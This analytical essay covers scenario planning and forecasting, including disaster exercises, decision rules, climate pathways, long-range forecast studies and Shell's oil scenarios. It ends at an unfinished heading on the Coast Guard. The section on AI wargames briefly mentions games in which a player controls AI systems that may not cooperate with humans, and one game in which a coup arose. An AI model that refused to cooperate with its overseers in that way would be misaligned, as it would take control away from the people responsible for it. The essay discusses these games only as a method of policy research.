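In July 2004, about 300 officials spent roughly a week in Baton Rouge planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, more than a million people fled, and the storm destroyed at least half a million buildings. The planners expected more than 60,000 deaths. The exercise was closer to a planning workshop than to a game between opponents, with officials working in groups to plan how to rescue, shelter and treat the people left behind.

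Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city thirteen months later. Some of the planning helped. Rescuers in boats used an idea from Pam, taking people to the nearest dry ground instead of all the way to a shelter, and medical teams set up treatment sites planned during the exercise. The evacuation by car went far better than planners had assumed in Pam. Louisiana had redesigned it after traffic jams during a real hurricane, Ivan, in September 2004.

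But the officials had not finished planning how to move people on from the dry ground. FEMA had postponed follow-up sessions for lack of money, and nobody had firmly arranged enough buses and drivers, so thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre. A US House committee later concluded that officials had only partly carried out Pam's lessons. The scenario also left out an important danger, because it had water coming over the levees, whereas in Katrina some of the city's floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top.

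Crimson Contagion, an exercise led by the US Department of Health and Human Services, ran from January to August 2019. Twelve states and many federal agencies, local health departments and hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza back from China, with a projected 110 million infections and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The draft report, which *The New York Times* published in March 2020, described agencies that disagreed about who was in charge, states that didn't know how to request supplies, and a country that couldn't make enough protective equipment. Officials also found they didn't have enough money to respond to such an outbreak.

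When a reporter asked what the government had done in response to the exercise, the White House cited a September 2019 order on improving influenza vaccines, which did nothing about masks. In the spring of 2020, states bid against one another for masks and ventilators, and federal agencies again disagreed about their responsibilities. COVID-19 began only a few months after the exercise, so even an energetic department couldn't have built many factories in time, but the government could have decided who was in charge. The influenza scenario also gave little warning of the faulty test kits that slowed the American response in February 2020.

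Both exercises exposed problems that later harmed people, but neither could fix them. A finding such as "evacuees will need buses" becomes useful when someone signs a contract for the buses, and a second exercise can test whether they arrive. Participants usually lack the authority or the budget to sign such a contract, and the senior people who have both often don't attend.

Neither match shows that exercises are good at prediction. Engineers had warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and epidemiologists had long expected another pandemic, so the organisers chose disasters that many people already feared. Journalists also look for a matching exercise after a disaster, but rarely write about the many exercises whose disasters never came.

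### Exercises about AI

Researchers in Cambridge and elsewhere developed Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games about AI. Teams play governments and technology companies, mainly American and Chinese. In each round they choose policies and decide which research to fund, some of it secretly, and facilitators work out the consequences. In a 2024 review of 43 games over four years, the organisers reported that races between the teams tended to make the world less stable, that players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and that stealing or protecting AI systems mattered a great deal.

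The AI Futures Project runs a shorter game that usually takes an afternoon. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading AI company and the government of China, and someone plays the AI systems. The project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, and the lie detector that led to a coup came from one of its games.

Players can discover moves in these games that they hadn't considered. Patterns in how the games turn out are much harder to interpret, because the facilitators decide facts that nobody knows. Suppose a team tries to steal a rival's best model. If the facilitators let the theft succeed on a die roll of two or higher, the players will soon conclude that security is vital. If it succeeds only on a six, they may hardly mention security. Assumptions about how quickly AI improves, and about whether the player who controls the AI wants to cooperate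 with humans, affect the results in the same way. A game that starts with AI about to automate research can't be used to predict whether AI will automate research.

The players also probably worry about AI more than most presidents or chief executives do, since they chose to spend an afternoon playing a superintelligence game, and they don't lose an election or a company if they choose badly. Because the 43 games had similar rules and facilitators, we can learn much less from them than from 43 independent ones. The organisers could learn more by running the same game with different rules for theft, or with players who think superintelligence is a fantasy, and checking which patterns still appear.

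Language models could also act as the players, which would let a team run a game hundreds of times overnight. But the results would be useful only if the models made roughly the same choices as people. The conflicts Green used may not be a fair test of this, because he put the descriptions on the internet and a model's training data may include the outcomes.

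## Using scenarios to choose between plans

Scenarios can show the retailer how a strike might unfold, but its directors still have to decide what to do with the second warehouse. They could sell it (plan A), sell it and rent a smaller one (plan B), or keep it (plan C).

The forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance to a strike that shuts the port for at least a week. Suppose she splits this into 20 per cent for a strike of up to four weeks and 10 per cent for a longer one, leaving 70 per cent for no such strike. These three futures differ only in how long the port is shut, so they wouldn't widen anyone's thinking. But exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The probabilities of the team's original strike, boom and recession scenarios needn't do so, because a strike and a boom could come in the same year and a quiet year would match none of the three.

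### Three rules and one table

The first three columns of numbers show what each plan would earn, in millions:

| Plan | No such strike (70%) | Short strike (20%) | Long strike (10%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sell | 10 | 2 | −8 | 6.6 | 11 | −8 |
| B: sell and rent | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 | 4 | 1 |
| C: keep | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 7 | 3 |

To find a plan's expected value, the directors multiply each result by its probability and add the products. For plan A this is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 6.6, the highest of the three plans.

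This rule needs probabilities, and it assumes that a gain of 8 million makes up for an equally likely loss of 8 million. That is reasonable for a large company that makes many such decisions, but not for one that the loss would bankrupt. But the probabilities often don't have to be exact. If a third of strikes are long, as in the table, plan A has the highest expected value until the chance of a strike reaches 44 per cent. Two directors who put that chance at 20 and 40 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose plan A.

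A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between what it earns and what the best plan would have earned. In a long strike plan A loses 8 while plan C earns 3, so A's regret is 11. One rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is B. The rule uses no probabilities, and it suits managers whose boards will judge them with hindsight. But the choice can depend on plans that nobody would adopt. Suppose plan D is to buy up air freight in advance and resell it during a long strike. It would lose 10 in the first two futures and earn 12 in the third. Directors following the rule would reject D, but including it raises the best possible result in a long strike from 3 to 12. The largest regret is now 11 for B and 9 for C, so the directors would switch to C and keep the warehouse because of a plan they had rejected.

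The most cautious rule is to choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, which here is plan C. The choice would still be C if a long strike had a one in a million chance. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the darkest scenario. If someone adds a scenario in which a fire destroys the stored stock and plan C loses 12, C no longer has the best worst case.

Plan B is a robust plan, meaning it does acceptably in many scenarios though it may be best in none. Choosing it over plan A costs the retailer 1.3 million in expected value. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) argue in *Future Indices* that robustness also has a price in technology policy, and that the more probable one scenario becomes, the less a government should pay to hedge against the others.

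### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Three futures are easy to compare but leave out most combinations of events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes a study of whether European competition law would still work as AI develops. The study's variables allowed 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so the researchers mostly examined one variable at a time. This can miss combined effects. The retailer, for example, might cope with a strike or a shortage of storage space but not both.

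Robust decision making uses a computer to find the conditions in which a plan fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The analysts start with a plan that somebody is already considering. They list what is uncertain, model how it affects the result, and decide what counts as failure. The computer runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. The analysts then look for conditions the failures share, change the plan to deal with them, and run it again.

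Suppose the retailer's analysts test plan A in 1,000 futures, varying the length of the strike, the price of emergency storage and the growth of trade, and it loses money in 180 of them. In 150 of those, the port is shut for more than three weeks and storage costs at least twice as much as usual. The directors could still sell the warehouse and pay another company now for the right to rent its space if the talks are stalled in May. If that cuts the failures to 40, they only have to decide whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify spending more.

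In ordinary scenario planning, people write the futures first and then test the plan in them. In robust decision making, they start with the plan and choose as scenarios the futures in which it would fail. People can usually agree that a plan would do badly in a long strike, for example, even if they disagree about how likely one is.

In 2010, Lempert and his colleague David Groves reported testing a water agency's long-term plan against many combinations of climate, demand and cost. The agency, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, supplies water east of Los Angeles. Its plan became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Allowing the agency to adjust the plan as conditions changed removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. A version that also expanded groundwater storage and recycling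 early, and added other measures if shortages seemed likely, removed more than 80 per cent.

Those percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities. The analysts choose the range for each uncertain quantity, and a wider range for rainfall would have produced more dry futures without making a drought any more likely. A simulation also can't reveal anything its model leaves out, such as the Panama railway, which was missing from Polyscene.

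Water agencies have decent models of water, but RAND's own advice on AGI relies on judgement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list government investments that they think would be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with policies that make sense on only one timeline, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs.

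They also admit that many of these preparations might not be ready in time if AI arrives as soon as some company leaders expect. The list is therefore robust to a late arrival but not to a very early one, when a government would need it most.

### The argument over climate probabilities

The longest dispute over whether to give scenarios probabilities is about climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. In its next assessment, the IPCC used them to project between 1.4 and 5.8 degrees of warming by 2100.

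Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* in 2001 that experts should estimate how likely different amounts of warming are. Someone planning for climate change needs to know whether 5.8 degrees of warming is a serious possibility or a remote one. If the experts didn't estimate this, their readers would make their own estimates with less knowledge. Readers may also treat every part of a range as equally likely, even though the hottest outcome requires both high emissions and a climate that responds strongly to them. If there were six equally likely emissions paths and three equally likely strengths of response, that combination would have a 1 in 18 chance.

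Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can observe the twenty-first century more than once. Emissions depend on people's choices, including those they make after reading about the scenarios. They feared that expert guesses presented as probabilities would hide how little anyone knew.

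The first half of their reply is weak, because a town that builds a sea wall is betting on some level of warming whether or not it has a probability for it. The second half is stronger, because a government deciding its own emissions policy can't sensibly treat that policy as a chance event. But the town has almost no influence over the world's emissions and can treat them as a chance event, so it may need probabilities for scenarios that the government can use without them.

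Schneider's warning about readers proved right. In 2011 climate researchers published four new pathways, also without probabilities. They named the highest RCP8.5, after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. It assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. The researchers who developed it described it as a kind of business-as-usual case, and many later studies presented it as what would happen without climate policy. Researchers also found it convenient because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model.

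In a 2020 *Nature* comment, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop treating RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. Reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They thought warming would be about 3 degrees under existing policies, compared with nearly 5 in RCP8.5. They still considered RCP8.5 useful for studying extreme risks, but wanted scenario developers to say how likely each pathway was.

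Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1 per cent, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that fossil fuel emissions had been lower than in the pathway, and that higher estimates of land-use emissions had made up the difference. The four pathways also hadn't moved far apart by 2020, so a good match up to then is weak evidence about 2100. Other defenders of RCP8.5 pointed out that moderate emissions could still cause severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if thawing soils release more carbon. This is a good reason to study severe warming, but it doesn't make the coal use in RCP8.5 any more likely.

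RCP8.5 also looked less strange in 2011, when China's coal use was growing very fast and solar power was still expensive. A probability attached to it then would have needed revising within a few years, and somebody would have had to make sure everyone using the pathway heard about the change.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of climate scenarios for a round of model comparisons called CMIP7. They dropped the old top level of emissions as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. The new set has seven scenarios, including a middle one that roughly continues current policies. Dropping the top level was a judgement about probability, but the designers gave no numerical probabilities for the seven scenarios, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely each one is.

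### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Scenario writers are right to leave out probabilities if nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested this by scoring decades-old forecasts in 2022. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of a list of countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people had answered similar questions, as well as questions about whether particular borders would change.

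They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the frequency with which such changes actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand. A forecaster can beat the second rule only by telling the risky countries from the safe ones. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Question | Experts in the subject | Other forecasters | Actual frequency | No change |
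|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but they were still informative at 25 years. Over that period, experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases in which a country openly went nuclear, and 9 per cent to the others. The other forecasters gave averages of 52 and 13 per cent. Expertise on borders didn't help forecasters predict what would happen to them, though both the experts and the other forecasters beat the simple rules.

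They managed this at about one country a minute. But the good result on nuclear weapons depends on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and on the judgement of at most 15 experts. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute whatever success they found to easy questions in a calm period of history.

A single nuclear attack by 2007 would also have reversed part of the result. In 1997 the experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of an attack within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. There was no attack, so the experts scored better. If there had been one, the experts' average score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85, which is worse than the 0.73 the others would have scored.

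The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. Someone who thinks a border has a 10 per cent chance of moving within five years, and that the risk is steady, should give it a 41 per cent chance of moving within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). People who write scenarios for 2050 can easily make the same mistake with dangers that look small in any one year.

Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead. The newer results suggest that this depends heavily on the subject. They weaken the claim that long-range probabilities are always uninformative, but they come from questions about single events, with many similar countries to compare. A whole climate pathway or AI future is much harder to forecast. Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, a public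 forecasting site, compared with the 0.25 that answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored. It also notes that when experts and highly accurate forecasters spent months debating the risk of extinction from AI, their estimates did not converge.

### Signposts and clusters of questions

Forecasters who can't predict much about 2050 may still predict next year well. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each long-term scenario, with answers that would show whether the world is moving towards it. Planners call an event that would show this a signpost if they name it in advance.

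RAND's "Triumphant China" scenario was set in 2050. To judge sooner whether China was heading that way, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether it would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. Taiwan kept the island, and China's official growth figure for 2023 was 5.2 per cent. These results are only weak evidence against the scenario, because almost nobody expected China to take the island or grow that fast even if it was on its way to triumph.

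A signpost is useful if it is much more common in one future than in the others. Suppose the union would hold a strike ballot by the end of April in 90 per cent of the futures with a strike and in 30 per cent of those without. Starting from 30 per cent, the forecaster should raise the chance of a strike to 56 per cent if there is a ballot:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.56

If there is no ballot, she should lower her estimate of the chance of a strike to 6 per cent. An angry speech by the union's leader might be more dramatic, but it should raise her estimate only from 30 to 31 per cent if he would give one in 95 per cent of the futures with a strike and 90 per cent of those without.

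This also shows how much a signpost is worth to the directors. Plan B has the higher expected value if there is a ballot, at 4.7 million, and plan A does if there isn't, at 9.3 million. The chance of a ballot is 48 per cent, so waiting until the end of April and then choosing is worth about 7.1 million on average, compared with 6.6 million for selling now. The directors should wait if the delay would cost them less than about half a million.

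They may not have to wait for the ballot. If forecasters raise its probability from 48 to 80 per cent, the chance of a strike rises to about 46 per cent, just past the point where plan B becomes better. This assumes that the news behind the new forecast affects the chance of a strike only by making a ballot more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock regard such early shifts in forecasts as the main advantage over the older practice in intelligence work, where analysts watched for listed events such as large troop movements.

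That practice had two other weaknesses. An analyst who has imagined a scenario tends to see signs of it everywhere, and people are poor judges of which events will matter. Scoblic and Tetlock mention a study of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at recognising historically important events as they happened. Precisely worded questions make it harder to misread events as signs of the scenario, and a varied cluster of questions prevents one unimportant event from deciding the matter. But a ballot, its announcement and a newspaper report of it are practically one signpost, and a forecaster who treats each as separate evidence will become far too confident.

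Organisations can also see a signpost and do nothing. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for AI policy, such as AI systems completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would use these triggers to start a review rather than as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached near-maximum scores on tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. A review allows for judgement about what a milestone means, but an organisation could still hold one and change nothing.

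### Expert probabilities for AI futures

Some researchers ask people how likely each scenario is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow version, it is a useful assistant that doesn't transform society.

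The institute first announced, in *Introducing LEAP*, that experts gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent. A reader commented that the survey had asked a different question, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. In the new version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

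Two experts can both answer 23 per cent and mean different things. One may be sure that 23 in every 100 panelists will choose "rapid". The other may think there is a 23 per cent chance that every panelist will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that none will. Only the second expert sees a real chance of progress so fast that nobody could deny it, so a government that read both answers as a 23 per cent chance of such progress would misunderstand the first.

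The question avoids a problem with most scenario sets by asking panelists to choose the closest of the three descriptions. Their answers therefore cover every possibility, even though no future will match any description in every detail. However, a world with much less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow, so the 28 per cent figure doesn't show how many experts expect AI to stall. In 2030, the panelists will decide which scenario happened based on their own opinions.

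An average can also hide disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions to such disagreement, and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later round that also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, which is closer to an ordinary forecasting question.

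A conditional probability is often more useful to a planner. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the same institute, asked 8 experts and 10 highly accurate forecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Their answers link a signpost to a scenario, as the 90 and 30 per cent did for the strike ballot. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people about AI risk to find the short-term questions whose answers would be most informative about the long term, and called the resulting diagrams "conditional trees".

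A government still can't learn from these probabilities what its own actions would change. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20 per cent chance of some event is little help to an official who wants to know whether a policy would lower it to 10. They suggest asking for a forecast under each policy, which would fill in a table like the retailer's.

### Foretell's trial of the joined method

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a version of Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal in 2020. Its project, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. Page and colleagues started with two questions, whether tensions between the United States and China would rise and whether the AI industry would boom by 2025. They wrote scenarios for three of the four combinations of answers and left out the one in which tensions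 ease and the industry declines, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

They then broke each scenario into trends, and each trend into things they could measure. To measure tension with China, they used trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The crowd forecast each measure, and the team compared these forecasts with projections from past data. For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The team divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a departure of 0.9. The average departure across the four measures was 0.6, which the team took as a sign of rising tension. This favoured the two scenarios in which relations got worse.

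The 0.6 depends on which measures the team chose and how it weighted them, and it isn't a probability. Page and colleagues didn't combine everything into one score for each scenario because they thought that, with so few measures, this would add more error than insight.

Trade turned out to be a poor measure of US-China relations, because it recovered during the pandemic while relations stayed bad. The crowd's forecast was also far too low. American trade in goods with China reached roughly $655 billion in 2021, according to the US Census Bureau, close to the projection of $647 billion. Trade may have been an unlucky example, since CSET reported in March 2021 that the crowd was outperforming projections in early results.

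By 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, as in the scenario that Foretell's early results slightly favoured. But that scenario also included deep divisions between the Pentagon and the AI industry, whereas in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with several leading AI companies. Many newspaper readers in 2020 could also have got one scenario out of three partly right.

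Page and colleagues called Foretell a proof of concept, and in January 2022 it became part of INFER, a larger forecasting programme for the American government. Researchers have tested short-term forecasting thoroughly, and scenario exercises less so. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who use scenarios and question clusters together make better long-term decisions than people who use only one.

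## The record in companies and governments

People who believe that scenarios improve long-term decisions usually cite companies, above all Shell, rather than experiments. In the usual story, Shell's planners imagined an oil crisis before 1973, its managers prepared for one, and the company then did better than its rivals. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) describes its decision makers as "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". The planners did foresee much of the crisis, but it is less clear how many managers acted on their warnings, or whether doing so made Shell richer.

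### What Shell's planners wrote before the oil shock

Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that a company forecast from January 1971 still put the 1975 price of oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel. Later in 1971, Pierre Wack's group at Shell presented its first scenarios. In one, past trends continued; in another, exporting governments tripled their tax on each barrel; in a third, the world economy grew slowly; and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack admits in *Scenarios* (1985) that although this set covered a wide range of futures, it gave managers nothing to act on.

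The planners then asked how much oil each exporting country had left and how much money its government could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would want higher prices rather than higher output. No exporter had both plenty of oil and a pressing need for cash, so none had a good reason to pump all the extra oil that America, Europe and Japan expected to import.

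In September 1972, Wack's group showed top managers six scenarios in two families. In the first family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when exporters and oil companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. The second family assumed there would be enough oil, and was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles": huge discoveries in every promising region, exporters happy to drain their reserves for the sake of their customers, and no wars or accidents, which there would be no spare capacity to cover. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 per cent chance of yielding enough oil. If there were four such regions with independent chances, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

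Shell's planners do not usually describe their method as forecasting. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) report that the company avoided probabilities and generally did not prefer one scenario to another. But Wack's group told managers that a disruption was the most likely outcome, and in 1973 it began to treat one as certain. Shell's most famous success was therefore partly a forecast, and it is fair to evaluate it as one.

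Shell's planners did fairly well. They were right that power was moving to the exporters and why. They were about two years off on the date, and the trigger was a war between Israel and its neighbours rather than a price negotiation. They also underestimated the size of the shock. Jefferson found that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel, while the official price of the main Gulf crude reached $11.65 a year later. Still, $6.15 was much closer than Shell's 1971 forecast.

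The dates of the documents matter because people can easily remember a warning as earlier and clearer than it was. Wack says that his 1973 scenarios compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and "the rapids" became the best-known image in scenario planning. Jefferson traces the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) describes a branching river in Wack's presentation of September 1972, but the drawing it reproduces comes from the 1974 book. Perhaps the planners used the image in talks before they printed it. The warnings printed before the October 1973 war were more cautious than the legend suggests. A report of May 1973 drew governments' attention to a scenario that threatened the industrial world, but called it "an extreme assumption".

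### What the managers did

After the 1972 presentation, Shell's top managers decided to use scenarios in the central offices and the larger national companies, and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Wack then presented the scenarios to the next level of management and thought he had won over a large share of them. Over the following months he found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

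Wack writes that the events of October 1973 soon convinced the rest of Shell's managers. The same events also convinced managers at every other oil company. He argues that Shell had an advantage because its people already had an explanation for what was happening, so its scattered national companies could each adjust without waiting for instructions. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare Shell's response with that of any other company.

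The investment most clearly linked to Shell's early scenarios was a bad one. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later said that his team's work led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. It left in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. The planners had correctly predicted that oil would become expensive, but Shell lost money because they misjudged what would replace it.

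Jefferson thinks the planners were most useful when they talked people out of plans. In 1975, when orders for chemicals were rising and Shell was considering a major expansion, he persuaded the chemicals planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. In November 1979, while oil prices were soaring, Shell's European office issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the price eventually fell again. Jefferson used it in 1981 to argue successfully against expanding the refineries, and the price collapsed at the end of 1985. "Hard Times" is in some ways a better example than the one from 1973, because it connects a dated scenario to a particular decision. But Jefferson was responsible for the scenario and is describing his own success some forty years later.

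### What historians and former staff dispute

Former colleagues at Shell disagree about how much credit is due and who deserves it. Jefferson objects to a well-known article's description of Wack as "The Man Who Saw the Future". He says that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland were incurable optimists who took seriously a scenario of peace and prosperity called "A New Belle Epoque", and that before the Iranian revolution they paid too little attention to the danger of another Middle Eastern crisis. Yet a 1977 Shell scenario included conflict in the Middle East, and a book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Jefferson also has a personal stake in the dispute, because he recalls telling Shell's chairman before the crisis that oil would reach $10 to $12 a barrel. If he remembers correctly, that was an impressive forecast.

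In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) argues that scenarios gained their standing through the business of "thought leadership", in which companies relied on the charisma of the people presenting the scenarios. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook also doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations, and attributes Wack's reputation to self-promotion and to associates who later sold management books. Turnbull agrees with much of this, but says Wack's own papers show that his forecasts did influence Shell.

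The scenarios also influenced Shell's lobbying. In October 1973 Wack and his colleagues visited the governments of oil-importing countries to persuade them to save energy. Shell had a commercial reason for this, because exporters would find it harder to threaten countries that could manage with less oil, and that would reduce the pressure for nationalisation. Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), describes the scenarios largely as tools of persuasion, which Shell used to answer claims that oil was running out. If she is right, they may have served the company well without improving anyone's judgement.

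Most people who tell the story have worked for Shell. Andersson points out that Shell even paid the historians who wrote its official history. That doesn't make them wrong. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive, report that the company came close to closing the scenario programme at least three times and that top managers largely ignored it in the 1980s. But insiders rarely know what their competitors were thinking. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. The historian Madureira credits Wack, Newland and James Akins with guessing what was coming. Akins, the American State Department's oil expert, published his warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973.

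Even a perfect account of Shell's experience in 1973 would be weak evidence for scenarios in general, because people chose the example after they knew how it had turned out. Shell produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios and updates between 1971 and 2013. If each round independently had a 10 per cent chance of containing something that later looked prophetic, the chance of at least one such round would be 97 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁴). Hundreds of other large companies were using scenarios by the early 1980s, and business schools don't teach the companies whose scenarios contained nothing useful. A fair test would have required listing the oil companies in 1972, recording which used scenarios, and comparing their results ten years later.

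### A workshop that failed

*Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls success stories about scenario planning "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures, which may reveal the conditions the method needs. Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright reported the best-known failure in 2002. They had run a scenario exercise for the senior managers of a company with serious strategic problems, but it did not produce the intended change of strategy.

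They explained this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who see serious risks both in carrying on and in changing course search hard for a better option if they think they can find one. If they lose hope of finding one, they protect themselves by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of what they already do. Hodgkinson and Wright thought the scenarios had pushed the managers into this state. The European Environment Agency concludes that managers may reject scenarios containing threats they have no workable response to.

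Richard Whittington, a strategy researcher at Oxford, reexamined the case in 2006 and put more weight on what people did in the sessions, including how the two academics ran them. Hodgkinson and Wright replied in the same journal that he had misinterpreted their account. An outsider can't tell who is right. Consultants who describe their own failure have some reason to blame their clients' psychology, but publishing a failure is also unusually honest. The case at least shows that a threatening scenario can make managers cling to their old plan, the opposite of what scenario planners promise.

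### Ideas that arrived late at NASA

A rejected scenario can still have some effect. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, which manages human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. The planning office picked a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the centre's leadership, and they wrote three futures. The centre would concentrate on managing programmes in one, running missions extremely well in another, and acting as an "integrator" that connected NASA with private companies and other countries in the third.

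Many of the centre's leaders thought private companies would never fly people into space. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the three futures and wrote their own, organised around destinations in space, as the centre's plans had always been. But the idea of an integrator came up in discussions during and after the retreat. In later years the centre formed alliances with companies, appointed a chief technologist and started to use the scenarios' vocabulary.

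The leaders were wrong about private spaceflight, since SpaceX carried astronauts to the space station in 2020. But it is hard to say how much the scenarios contributed to the centre's change of mind. NASA began paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, and it retired its shuttles in 2011 without a replacement. Those decisions would have forced the centre to work with private companies even without the scenarios. The researcher who led the study had also spent more than thirty years at NASA, which gave him access to the discussions but makes him another insider.

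The three futures also mostly described what the centre might choose to become. A scenario in the stricter sense would have described a world where private rockets were cheap, or one where they kept exploding, and let the leaders decide what the centre should do. The leaders might have found that easier to discuss, because nobody would have been telling them to give up their traditional role.

### The Coast Guard's repeated exercise

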